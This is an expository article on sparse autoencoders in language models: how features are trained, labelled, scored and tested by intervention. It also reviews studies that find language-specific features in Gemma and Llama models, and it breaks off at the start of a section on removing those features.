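# Sparse autoencoder features for language and time in language models

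## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how can its label be tested?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Many of those directions respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code, or text in French. Two groups showed in 2023 that the method works on small models. Within about a year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.

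Labeling a direction is fairly easy, but it takes much more work to test whether the label is right and whether the model uses the property. Language and time are good properties to test because anyone can check whether a text is in French or mentions a Tuesday without assuming anything about the model.

### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Much of this research uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

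Such a list is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The simplest guess about how a model stores a property is that the property has its own direction in that space, and that the activation reaches further along the direction when the property is more strongly present. But only 2,304 directions can all be at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably keeps track of more things than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models fit in the rest by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

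$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{g}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{g}_j$ is the direction of property $j$, $a_j \ge 0$ is its strength, and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. Nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one token. That condition makes the crowding tolerable, since two overlapping directions interfere only when both are active. It is still a hypothesis: Templeton and colleagues, whose work rests on it, call it useful and admit that it has had little testing.

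A sparse autoencoder tries to work this sum backwards. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The function $\sigma$ stops strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and together they make up the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, together with the number $f_i$ that gives its strength on a token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues for treating a feature as a pair of vectors, though people often talk as if it were only the direction. The encoder vector determines when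 the feature switches on, and the decoder vector determines what it adds. The two can point in different directions, which matters when researchers remove features.

Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the autoencoder to lower a loss. In the original version, with every $\mathbf{d}_i$ held at length one, the loss is

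$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises total strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. It also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this side effect in *Jumping Ahead*. For example, if a feature's true strength is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 2$ a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.

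Their remedy, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its L0 penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values on each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit across a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens get more active features than others.

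The largest sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and roughly 65% never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The reconstructions from their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by replacing GPT-4's real activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on the more usual measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero, but zeroing is so destructive that even a reconstruction that does substantial damage can score high.

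Even a small reconstruction error would not show that an autoencoder had found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. Three explained around 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions; one of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, but when some properties were more common than others, as in real text, it recovered only 43% and the others 7–9%. In real language models, the true directions are not known, so this check isn't possible, and dictionaries trained from different random starts contain partly different directions.

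A transcoder has the same two-part structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse set of features. Its features therefore describe a step between two states of the model, instead of a single state as in a sparse autoencoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain the advantage in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one sentence might show that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP activates a particular feature after it, but on another sentence an English-surname feature might activate that same feature. Experiments on individual sentences therefore cannot establish what the MLP does in general. A transcoder's weights from its inputs to its features are fixed, so a researcher can look up the connection in them. The transcoders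 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

### Where labels come from

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly (its top activating examples) and look for what they have in common. No one can do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used another language model to write a short description of each feature from forty passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. This costs about $200 per million features. The label depends on which passages are used. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples are specific but miss the weaker cases, while descriptions based on an even spread of strengths can be too broad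 to be informative.

A label is a prediction about when the feature is active, so one can score it. In detection, a language model gets the label and some whole passages and guesses which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older method, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. These methods catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "de", but only in French text. The label "the word *de*" could do well at fuzzing, because the marked tokens really are "de", but worse at detection, because the model could also pick Spanish and Portuguese passages that contain the word. Detection doesn't test whether the model can tell which token activated the feature. Scores that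 rely on a feature's own top examples favor labels that are too broad. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" for which the label "stop" scored well.

Two quantities sit behind all this. Specificity is the share of a feature's active tokens on which the property is really there. Sensitivity is the share of cases of the property on which the feature is active:

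$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{property} \mid f_i > 0), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{property})$$

Specificity here means what statisticians call precision, which differs from specificity in medicine. Top activating examples give evidence about specificity but not sensitivity, because the feature was active in all of them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of several chosen features. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, but weak ones fitted it less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Sensitivity was harder for them to measure, because that requires a fair sample of text about the bridge, gathered without using the feature.

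*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests features without showing their labels to the language model that writes the test passages. The model sees passages that activate a feature and writes ten more of the same kind, and the test counts how often the feature is active on them. Of 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 were active on half the new passages or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual real examples, so poor passages don't explain the failures. About 6% of well-labelled features therefore miss much of what their labels cover. The true share is probably higher, because the method had to discard nearly four fifths of the sampled features as too rare or too dependent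 on long context. On average, features from wider dictionaries were active on fewer of the new passages.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for language features. Anyone can collect French text without consulting a feature or its label, then measure sensitivity by counting how often the feature activates on that text. Examples of dates and weekdays are nearly as easy to collect, but text that "has something to do with the 1990s" is much harder.

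A label's score can depend heavily on how the test is run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label, or the label's wording. It then measured how far the scores reflected stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable and anything below 0.5 is poor. Detection was the most stable method, with reliability of 0.75 and 0.85 on the two models when only the label-writing model changed, but this fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a new random draw of passages. Fuzzing never exceeded 0.35. Mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections even though individual features changed rank, so a stable average doesn't show that individual scores are reliable.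 A single score for one feature, such as one offered to support the label "French", deserves little weight unless someone has repeated the measurement.

Even a reliable label score would not show whether a feature's pattern comes from what the model learned or from the text itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got label scores surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. Language features seem especially prone to this problem, because even a transformer that has learned nothing receives Japanese tokens when it is given Japanese text.

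### Changing a feature

Even a good label describes only when a feature is active, and the effect of changing the feature is a separate question. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by their statistical association with the right answer on tasks of this kind. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter the size of the first.

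They picked this example after seeing the results, but the general argument does not depend on it. Natural text reveals a model's output only for the activations that natural text produces. Imagine activations of two numbers, where the second is always 0 on ordinary prompts. A model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ then behave identically on everything anyone observes, and come apart as soon as an edit touches $x_2$. Across four pairings of model and autoencoder, a regression on natural prompts got the direction of a removal's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, while a calculation from the model's own gradients got it right in 91–97%. (The regression looked only at the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt. That probably helps explain how it did worse than a coin toss.)

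So researchers intervene. The most direct removal subtracts the feature's own contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this to whole sets of features by subtracting the sum of their contributions. The same edit can set the strength to any chosen value $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature, setting $c$ to the feature's average value is called mean-ablation, and setting it to an extreme value is called clamping. This form of the edit leaves the reconstruction error in place. The alternative is to change $f_i$, decode, and give the model the reconstruction, which discards the error and so mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of an inaccurate reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026),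 a survey of 138 studies, points to an easy check: setting the feature to the value it already has should change nothing.

Directional ablation removes everything that lies along the direction, whatever strength the encoder gives. With $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use this version on features for particular languages.

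Directional ablation and subtraction can give different results. Take the activation $(3, 4)$ and a feature with direction $(1, 0)$. Directional ablation leaves $(0, 4)$, whatever strength the encoder gives the feature. Suppose that strength is only 2, which the L1 penalty alone could cause. Subtraction then leaves $(1, 4)$, and a later layer that reads along $(1, 0)$ still gets a value of 1. If the strength is 0, subtraction changes nothing.

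Directional ablation removes more than subtraction, but some of what it removes may belong to other features. The activation $(3, 4)$ is also 5 times the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If that direction is a different feature, and the only one active, then ablating $(1, 0)$ removes part of it, and any change in the output comes from a feature the experiment was not meant to test. Such overlap is unavoidable in a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions. Subtraction tests the effect of the contribution this dictionary assigns to the feature, while directional ablation tests the effect of removing everything along the feature's direction.

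If either removal makes the model perform worse, the model needed something in that place on those inputs. If performance doesn't get worse, we can conclude little, because the model may also carry the same information elsewhere.

Steering goes the other way and adds a direction while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ may be a feature's direction or a simpler vector. The common alternative is the difference-of-means vector (DiffMean), which is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, such as French minus English. Successful steering shows that pushing activations along $\mathbf{v}$ is enough to produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way, especially as the pushes are often far outside the normal range. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge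 after Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge's feature to ten times its highest observed strength. At around a hundred times the maximum, models tend to repeat one token endlessly.

Activation patching avoids unnatural values by copying. The researcher runs the model on prompt A and on prompt B, puts the activation from A into the run on B, and watches whether the output moves towards A's. A whole activation holds a great many things at once, so the copied answer shows only that the relevant information was somewhere in there. To narrow it down one can copy a single direction:

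$$\mathbf{x}'_B = \mathbf{x}_B + \hat{\mathbf{d}}\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{x}_B)$$

Patching along a direction can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct a case in which a model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. The activations are $(2, 0, 1)$ for A and $(0, 0, 0)$ for B, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. Later layers ignore the first number, and the second never varies on ordinary inputs. Patching from A into B along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes B's activation to $(1, 1, 0)$ and its output to 1, the same as A's. By the usual standard the patch is a complete success, yet it leaves the third number unchanged. It uses the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which does.

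An interchange intervention asks for more than a changed answer. It starts from a proposed variable with a proposed location and uses two prompts, a base and a source. Say the base is "Two days after Monday is", the source is "Four days after Friday is", and the proposed variable is the starting day. The researcher replaces only the part of the base activation thought to hold the starting day:

$$\mathbf{x}'_{\text{base}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})$$

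where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the proposed location. For a claim about one feature, $R$ has the single column $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer Sunday, two days after Friday. Wednesday would mean that the swap did nothing, and Tuesday that it carried over the source's finished answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the output matches the prediction:

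$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with the predicted output after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

With seven weekdays, guessing gets about 14%. The test is demanding because the predicted answer often appears in neither original run.

Distributed alignment search learns $R$ by gradient descent. The model stays fixed while $R$ is adjusted so that swaps on a set of training pairs give the predicted outputs as often as possible, and the result is then scored by its accuracy on new pairs. The subspace it finds need not line up with any feature, so its accuracy is a useful reference for how well a subspace of that size can do. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method requires someone to propose the variable in advance. Because the search selects for swaps that give the predicted outputs, regardless of how they do so, it can settle on a direction like $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ above. A high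 score is more convincing when it holds on new kinds of prompt and when the same search fails for a variable that the model does not need to compute.

### What to compare with

A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so measuring a feature's effect requires a control. The standard control is a random direction of the same length as the edit. If ablating a "French feature" damages French text no more than that, the label doesn't explain the damage. Experiments often match the number of features instead, as *Decodability is Not Causality* does with its random sets. That is a weaker match if the random sets include inactive features, since subtracting a feature of strength zero changes nothing. Random directions can also be a weak control. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps any given one by about 1/48, so it mostly pushes in directions the model may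 barely use. Other real features, matched for size, are a stricter control.

Researchers also need to measure changes in the properties that an intervention should leave alone. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the targeted property by the average change in all the others, and a ratio near 1 means general damage. The paper also reports that similarity scores can be misleading because they often ignore whether two directions point the same way or opposite ways. In one test model, trying to switch a property on along a reversed direction produced a measured effect of exactly 0.0.

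Features can also be compared with dense baselines, which are methods that work on whole activations without a dictionary. The main ones are the difference-of-means vector and the linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). Templeton and colleagues compared seven features with difference vectors made from one or two examples each. Five features steered the model where the vectors failed, and the other two worked as well as the vectors. Vectors made from so few examples are a very weak baseline, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that vectors made from more data might match or beat features.

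Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them. These autoencoders could hardly have learned the right directions, but they did about as well as ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting known properties from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on a benchmark of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). The edit result is the most worrying, because edits are supposed to be a stronger kind of evidence. A good benchmark average, even for interventions, is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature's label is correct.

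### Four claims about a feature

"This is a French feature" can mean at least four things, each a stronger claim than the one before, and evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next.

1. **The feature correlates with the property.** It is stronger on French text than on other text. Top activating examples and label scores can support this much.

2. **The feature is selective for the property.** It is active on most French text and on little else, including the near misses: Spanish, or an English sentence with a French name in it. This needs both specificity and sensitivity, measured on text that someone chose without looking at the feature.

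3. **Changing the feature changes behaviour.** Removing it damages French, or adding it produces French, by more than an equally large edit elsewhere would, and other abilities stay roughly as they were.

4. **The feature is a variable that the model uses.** On ordinary inputs the model encodes the property there, and its later computation draws on that value in a consistent way, so that swapping the value has the predicted consequence in one context after another. Researchers disagree about how much consistency to ask for, but a feature that steers the model only at ten times its natural strength has not yet met this standard.

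## Do sparse autoencoders find features that track the language of a text?

One of the earliest features studied closely responds to Arabic script. Researchers found it in a 2023 project that trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The feature is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Farsi and Urdu are not closely related to Arabic, but all three use versions of the same alphabet, so the feature seems to track the writing system more than the language.

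To measure its specificity, the researchers had to decide which of millions of tokens were in Arabic script. They could do this from the characters alone, because Arabic letters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Each string $s$ got a score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The score is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in text generally. Arabic-script text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, about 620 times its normal share. That percentage rose with the feature's strength, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its strength exceeded 5.

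As a measure of sensitivity, the correlation between the feature's strength and the score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. This number also reflects specificity, because a correlation drops when the feature is active on the wrong tokens as well as when it is inactive on the right ones. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another Arabic-script feature was active. Many Arabic letters also take up two tokens, and the main feature was active only on the second, while another feature covered the first. Several features in the dictionary cover the script together, so the sensitivity of any one of them understates their combined sensitivity.

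A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first feature's, so the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The neuron (one of the numbers that the MLP computes internally) most similar to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Three ways to select language features

Researchers chose the Arabic feature by hand partly because it was easy to check. Finding features for ten or fifteen languages among the tens of thousands of features in each layer requires an automatic rule. The choice of rule affects which features count as language features.

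Deng and colleagues rank features by how much stronger they are in one language than in the others. If $\mu_i^L$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the tokens of language $L$, and there are $K$ languages, the score is

$$\nu_i^L = \mu_i^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_i^I$$

The scores were computed on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 sentences in each of ten languages. The sentences come from Flores-200, which translates the same sentences into 200 languages, so differences in topic can't explain the scores. In most languages the top feature scored far above the second, and a randomly chosen feature scored close to zero.

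The score depends on how strongly a feature activates, so a feature shared between languages can rank above one exclusive to a single language. For example, a feature that averages 10 on French, 6 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages has a French score of $10 - 6/9 \approx 9.3$. A feature that averages 3 on French and 0 on every other language scores 3, though it is the better French detector. The first feature also scores $6 - 10/9 \approx 4.9$ for Spanish. In practice, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

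A different rule looks at how often a feature is active and ignores how strongly. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, first measure the share of tokens $p_i^k$ on which feature $i$ is active in each language $k$. They then divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

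$$H_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \ln q_i^k, \qquad q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_m p_i^m}$$

If a feature's activation rates in three languages are 0.60, 0.03 and 0.03, the normalised shares are about 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy is about 0.37. Three equal rates give the maximum entropy, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Rates a hundred times lower (0.0060, 0.0003 and 0.0003) give the same entropy as the first set because normalisation removes the overall level, so a feature with low entropy could still be inactive almost all the time.

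Andrylie and colleagues therefore require a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. Such a feature counts as specific to one language if its rate in every other language is less than half of its highest rate. They apply these thresholds to 15 languages, with 1,000 to 3,000 examples of each, using autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B.

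The last threshold is loose. A feature active on 20% of English tokens and 9% of the tokens in each of the other fourteen languages would pass it. Most of the selected features have low entropy, but one English feature has an entropy of 1.90, about the same as a feature equally active in six or seven languages ($e^{1.90} \approx 6.7$).

Both of these rules need text in many languages. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, replace the other languages with gibberish. For each of 100 sentences in the target language, their method draws random tokens from the model's vocabulary to make a sequence of similar length. Let $\rho_i^{\text{lang}}$ be the share of real sentences in which feature $i$ is active at least once, and $\rho_i^{\text{rand}}$ the same share for the random sequences. The method keeps

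$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{i : \rho_i^{\text{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{i : \rho_i^{\text{rand}} \ge \tau\}$$

that is, the features active in nearly all the sentences, minus those active in nearly all the gibberish. The second group includes features for punctuation and whitespace, and one feature that is active on 88% of all tokens. In their main analysis $\tau = 1$. A feature active in all 100 Polish sentences and all 100 random sequences is then out, and so is one active in only 99 of the Polish sentences. A feature active in all 100 Polish sentences and 99 random sequences stays in.

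This rule does not compare the target with another real language, so a feature active in every Portuguese sentence and every Spanish one would pass. Wong and colleagues later checked for this by measuring the top feature for each of five languages (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese) on all five. They found that each non-English feature was strong on its own language and near zero on the rest. But Portuguese was the only Romance language and Polish the only Slavic one, so the check left out the languages most likely to be confused with those two.

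### How many there are, and in which layers

Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million, across 15 languages and 16 layers. That averages $540 / (15 \times 16) = 2.25$ features per language per layer. Wong and colleagues found a similar number in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, typically fewer than five per language, and the number stabilized by about 100 sentences.

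Individual languages differ widely from the average of 2.25. Andrylie and colleagues list 5 features for Spanish, 13 for German, 26 for Russian and 37 for Vietnamese. With 5 features over 16 layers, most layers have no Spanish feature by this rule. Those layers probably still have information about Spanish, in features that are active on fewer than 10% of tokens or that Portuguese text also activates. The ranking that Deng and colleagues use can't show how many features track a language either, because it has a top feature even if none does.

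Andrylie and colleagues found most of their features in the middle and late layers. Of the 503 features they found that were shared between languages, those shared by two to eight languages were also in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle ones. This fits a common view of these models, in which early layers turn words into something less tied to a language and late layers turn it back into words. Wong and colleagues found the most features in the earliest and latest layers and fewer in between, with much stronger activity in the late layers. Their results agree with those of Andrylie and colleagues on the late layers but not on the early ones. The two studies used different models, and one examined MLP outputs while the other examined the residual stream, which also carries everything from earlier layers.

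The features also pick out different things at different depths. According to the labels, early features mostly cover word endings, common words and punctuation, and later ones cover phrases and sentence structure. Andrylie and colleagues also multiplied feature directions by the matrix that turns activations into word predictions. Early directions tended to promote generic or mixed-language tokens, while later ones more often promoted words in the feature's own language. For example, one of the Spanish features in layer 13 promotes "es", "fue", "era" and "puede" (is, was, used to be, can).

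### A foreign noun in a Spanish sentence

A feature could pass all three rules just by responding to individual Spanish tokens such as "galería", regardless of the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues tested this with code-switching, the mixing of languages within one text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how active the language features were on the noun, with and without the words before it.

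French and Korean nouns on their own barely activated the Spanish feature. After a Spanish beginning, they activated it more, though still less than a Spanish noun in the same place did, and they activated their own language's feature less. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. Other language combinations and the other two models gave similar results.

So the Spanish feature depends on context as well as on the token. The effect may be larger on French because French is closely related to Spanish, but the two languages also share an alphabet and many similar words, and this experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Attention, the part of a layer that carries information between tokens, might also explain part of the result, because it mixes earlier words into later positions even in an untrained transformer. Deeper layers have had more chances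 to do this. Running the same test on a model with random weights would show how much of the effect depends on training.

### Language, script, common words or topic

Spanish text differs from other text in several ways, most obviously in script, and a feature could track any of them. Of the 15 languages that Andrylie and colleagues used, Hindi, Thai and Korean each have a script that none of the others uses. A feature that detected only Devanagari, the Hindi script, would look like a Hindi feature, even though Marathi and Nepali also use that script. Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian are better tests because they share an alphabet, as do Russian and Bulgarian. Features exist for all of these languages, so script can't be the whole explanation. A more direct test compares one language written in two scripts.

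Common words are harder to rule out as an explanation. A Spanish sentence of 25 tokens might easily contain four instances of "de", "la" and "que", which is 16% of its tokens. A feature active on just those words could meet the 10% threshold, and since nearly every Spanish sentence has at least one of them, it could meet the 98% threshold too. The gibberish filter might not remove it, because a random sequence rarely contains any particular word. The code-switching result is evidence against a feature that is active only on common words, because the swapped nouns were not common Spanish words. But a feature that responded to having recently seen "de" and "la" would produce much the same result.

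This may not matter much in practice, since common words are among the best evidence of a text's language. It does matter for the claim that the model has one internal quantity for "Spanish", because many of the selected features look more like features for parts of a language, such as the Arabic "al-". Andrylie and colleagues report that features for the same language are often active on the same tokens, and that some rise and fall together.

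A language feature can also respond to topic. One Korean feature in layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B is active on about 27% of Korean tokens and has a very low entropy of 0.155, but its automatic label is about King Sejong, the Joseon dynasty and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The label came from the strongest activations, which include English, German and Vietnamese sentences about Korean subjects. In detection, this label produced no false positives but found only 4% of the passages that activate the feature. The strong activations suggest that the feature tracks Korean subjects, but the weak ones are far more numerous and suggest that it tracks the Korean language.

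Some features have no such obvious connection. A Japanese feature in layer 8 is strongly active on Bulgarian word parts, a Turkish one in layer 10 on the verb endings of Romance languages, and a Vietnamese one in layer 5 on Romanian place names. They pass the entropy rule because it counts how often a feature is active. A few very strong activations on Bulgarian hardly change a rate measured over tens of thousands of tokens, but they can dominate the top examples used to label the feature. A rule based on average strength would penalise them more. It is unclear whether these features combine two things that the model treats as related or whether the autoencoder has put two unrelated things in one entry.

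### Identifying languages by counting features

If the selected features really are specific and sensitive, it should be possible to tell the language of a new text from them. Andrylie and colleagues tried this in the simplest way. For each language $k$ they took its set of selected features $F_k$ from all layers and counted activations over the text:

$$s_k = \sum_{\text{tokens}}\ \sum_{i \in F_k} \mathbf{1}[f_i > 0]$$

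where $\mathbf{1}[f_i > 0]$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The language with the highest count wins. They tested this on WiLI-2018, a standard collection of texts for language identification, against the same procedure with neurons and against fastText, a widely used text classifier that works from the text alone.

On Llama 3.2 1B the features did slightly worse than fastText, and the neurons did badly. The results on Gemma 2 are more revealing. This is the share of texts that each method identified correctly:

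| Method | All 15 languages | English | Average of the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| Features, Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 2B | 89.8% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 92.2% | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |

The features are as accurate as fastText on languages other than English. This is good evidence that they are sensitive to language on text that wasn't used to select them. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders are needed, since neurons do just as well on the larger Gemma model. It also provides little evidence about what the model does with the information, because fastText gets the same accuracy without a language model.

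Counting features favors languages that have more of them. The method classified one German test sentence as Russian. The sentence introduces the Russian chess player Olga Girya and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A Russian feature in layer 10 was active on the pieces of her name in both alphabets, which suggests that it responds to Russian names more than to Russian text. Russian also had 26 features to German's 13, which probably contributed to the error.

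### The English exception

The near-total failure on English has the same cause, at least in part. English had the fewest features of the 15 languages in both Gemma models, so a few stray activations of another language's features were enough for the method to choose that language instead. On Gemma 2 9B, only 47% of the texts it labeled Turkish were Turkish. Given how rarely it misclassified texts in the other fourteen languages, at least 86% of the English texts must have been labeled Turkish, so the "Turkish" features must have activated on English too.

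English is a difficult case in all three studies. Deng and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis because it is the main language of most models and often behaves differently. Wong and colleagues found fewer features for English than for other languages, and the top one was barely active even on English text. Removing it had almost no effect, whereas removing the features of other languages worsened predictions in those languages. Labels for the English features in Llama 3.2 1B were also poor. Their detection accuracy averaged 0.59, compared with 0.86 for German and 0.50 for guessing.

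The text used to train the autoencoders may partly explain this. For Llama 3.2 1B, 74% of the documents were English, and the rest were German, French, Spanish and Italian. All five languages had fewer language-specific features than the ten languages that were not in the training text. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that with so much English to reconstruct, the autoencoder learns finer distinctions within it, and the resulting features do not always activate often enough to pass their thresholds. Two of the English features in the last layer do seem to divide the language by style. One responds mostly to conversation and stories, and the other to lists, dates and formal writing.

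The autoencoder's structure may also contribute to this. Every reconstruction starts from the same fixed vector, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which the sparsity penalty does not apply to. If most of the training text is English, that vector can capture what English activations have in common, and only the other languages need features to mark how they differ. English would then have no feature of its own, even if the model represents English clearly.

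Wong and colleagues suggest that the lack of clear English features comes more from the model than from the autoencoder's dictionary. In their account, general concepts are entangled with English in a model trained mostly on English, so the autoencoder has no separate English part to isolate. Features that belong to no particular language were somewhat stronger on English text. This fits their account, but it would also fit a dictionary shaped by English data. Training autoencoders for the same model on an even mixture of languages would help decide between the two explanations. If clear English features then appeared, their absence so far would be mostly due to the dictionary.

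## Does changing a language feature change the model's language, and nothing else?

A model might not need a feature that is active on French text. To find out, researchers remove language features and see which languages the model gets worse at, or add them and see which language it writes in. Both kinds of edit have worked. But vectors made without a sparse autoencoder work about as well, and sometimes much better, which limits what researchers can conclude about the features.

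### Removing language features

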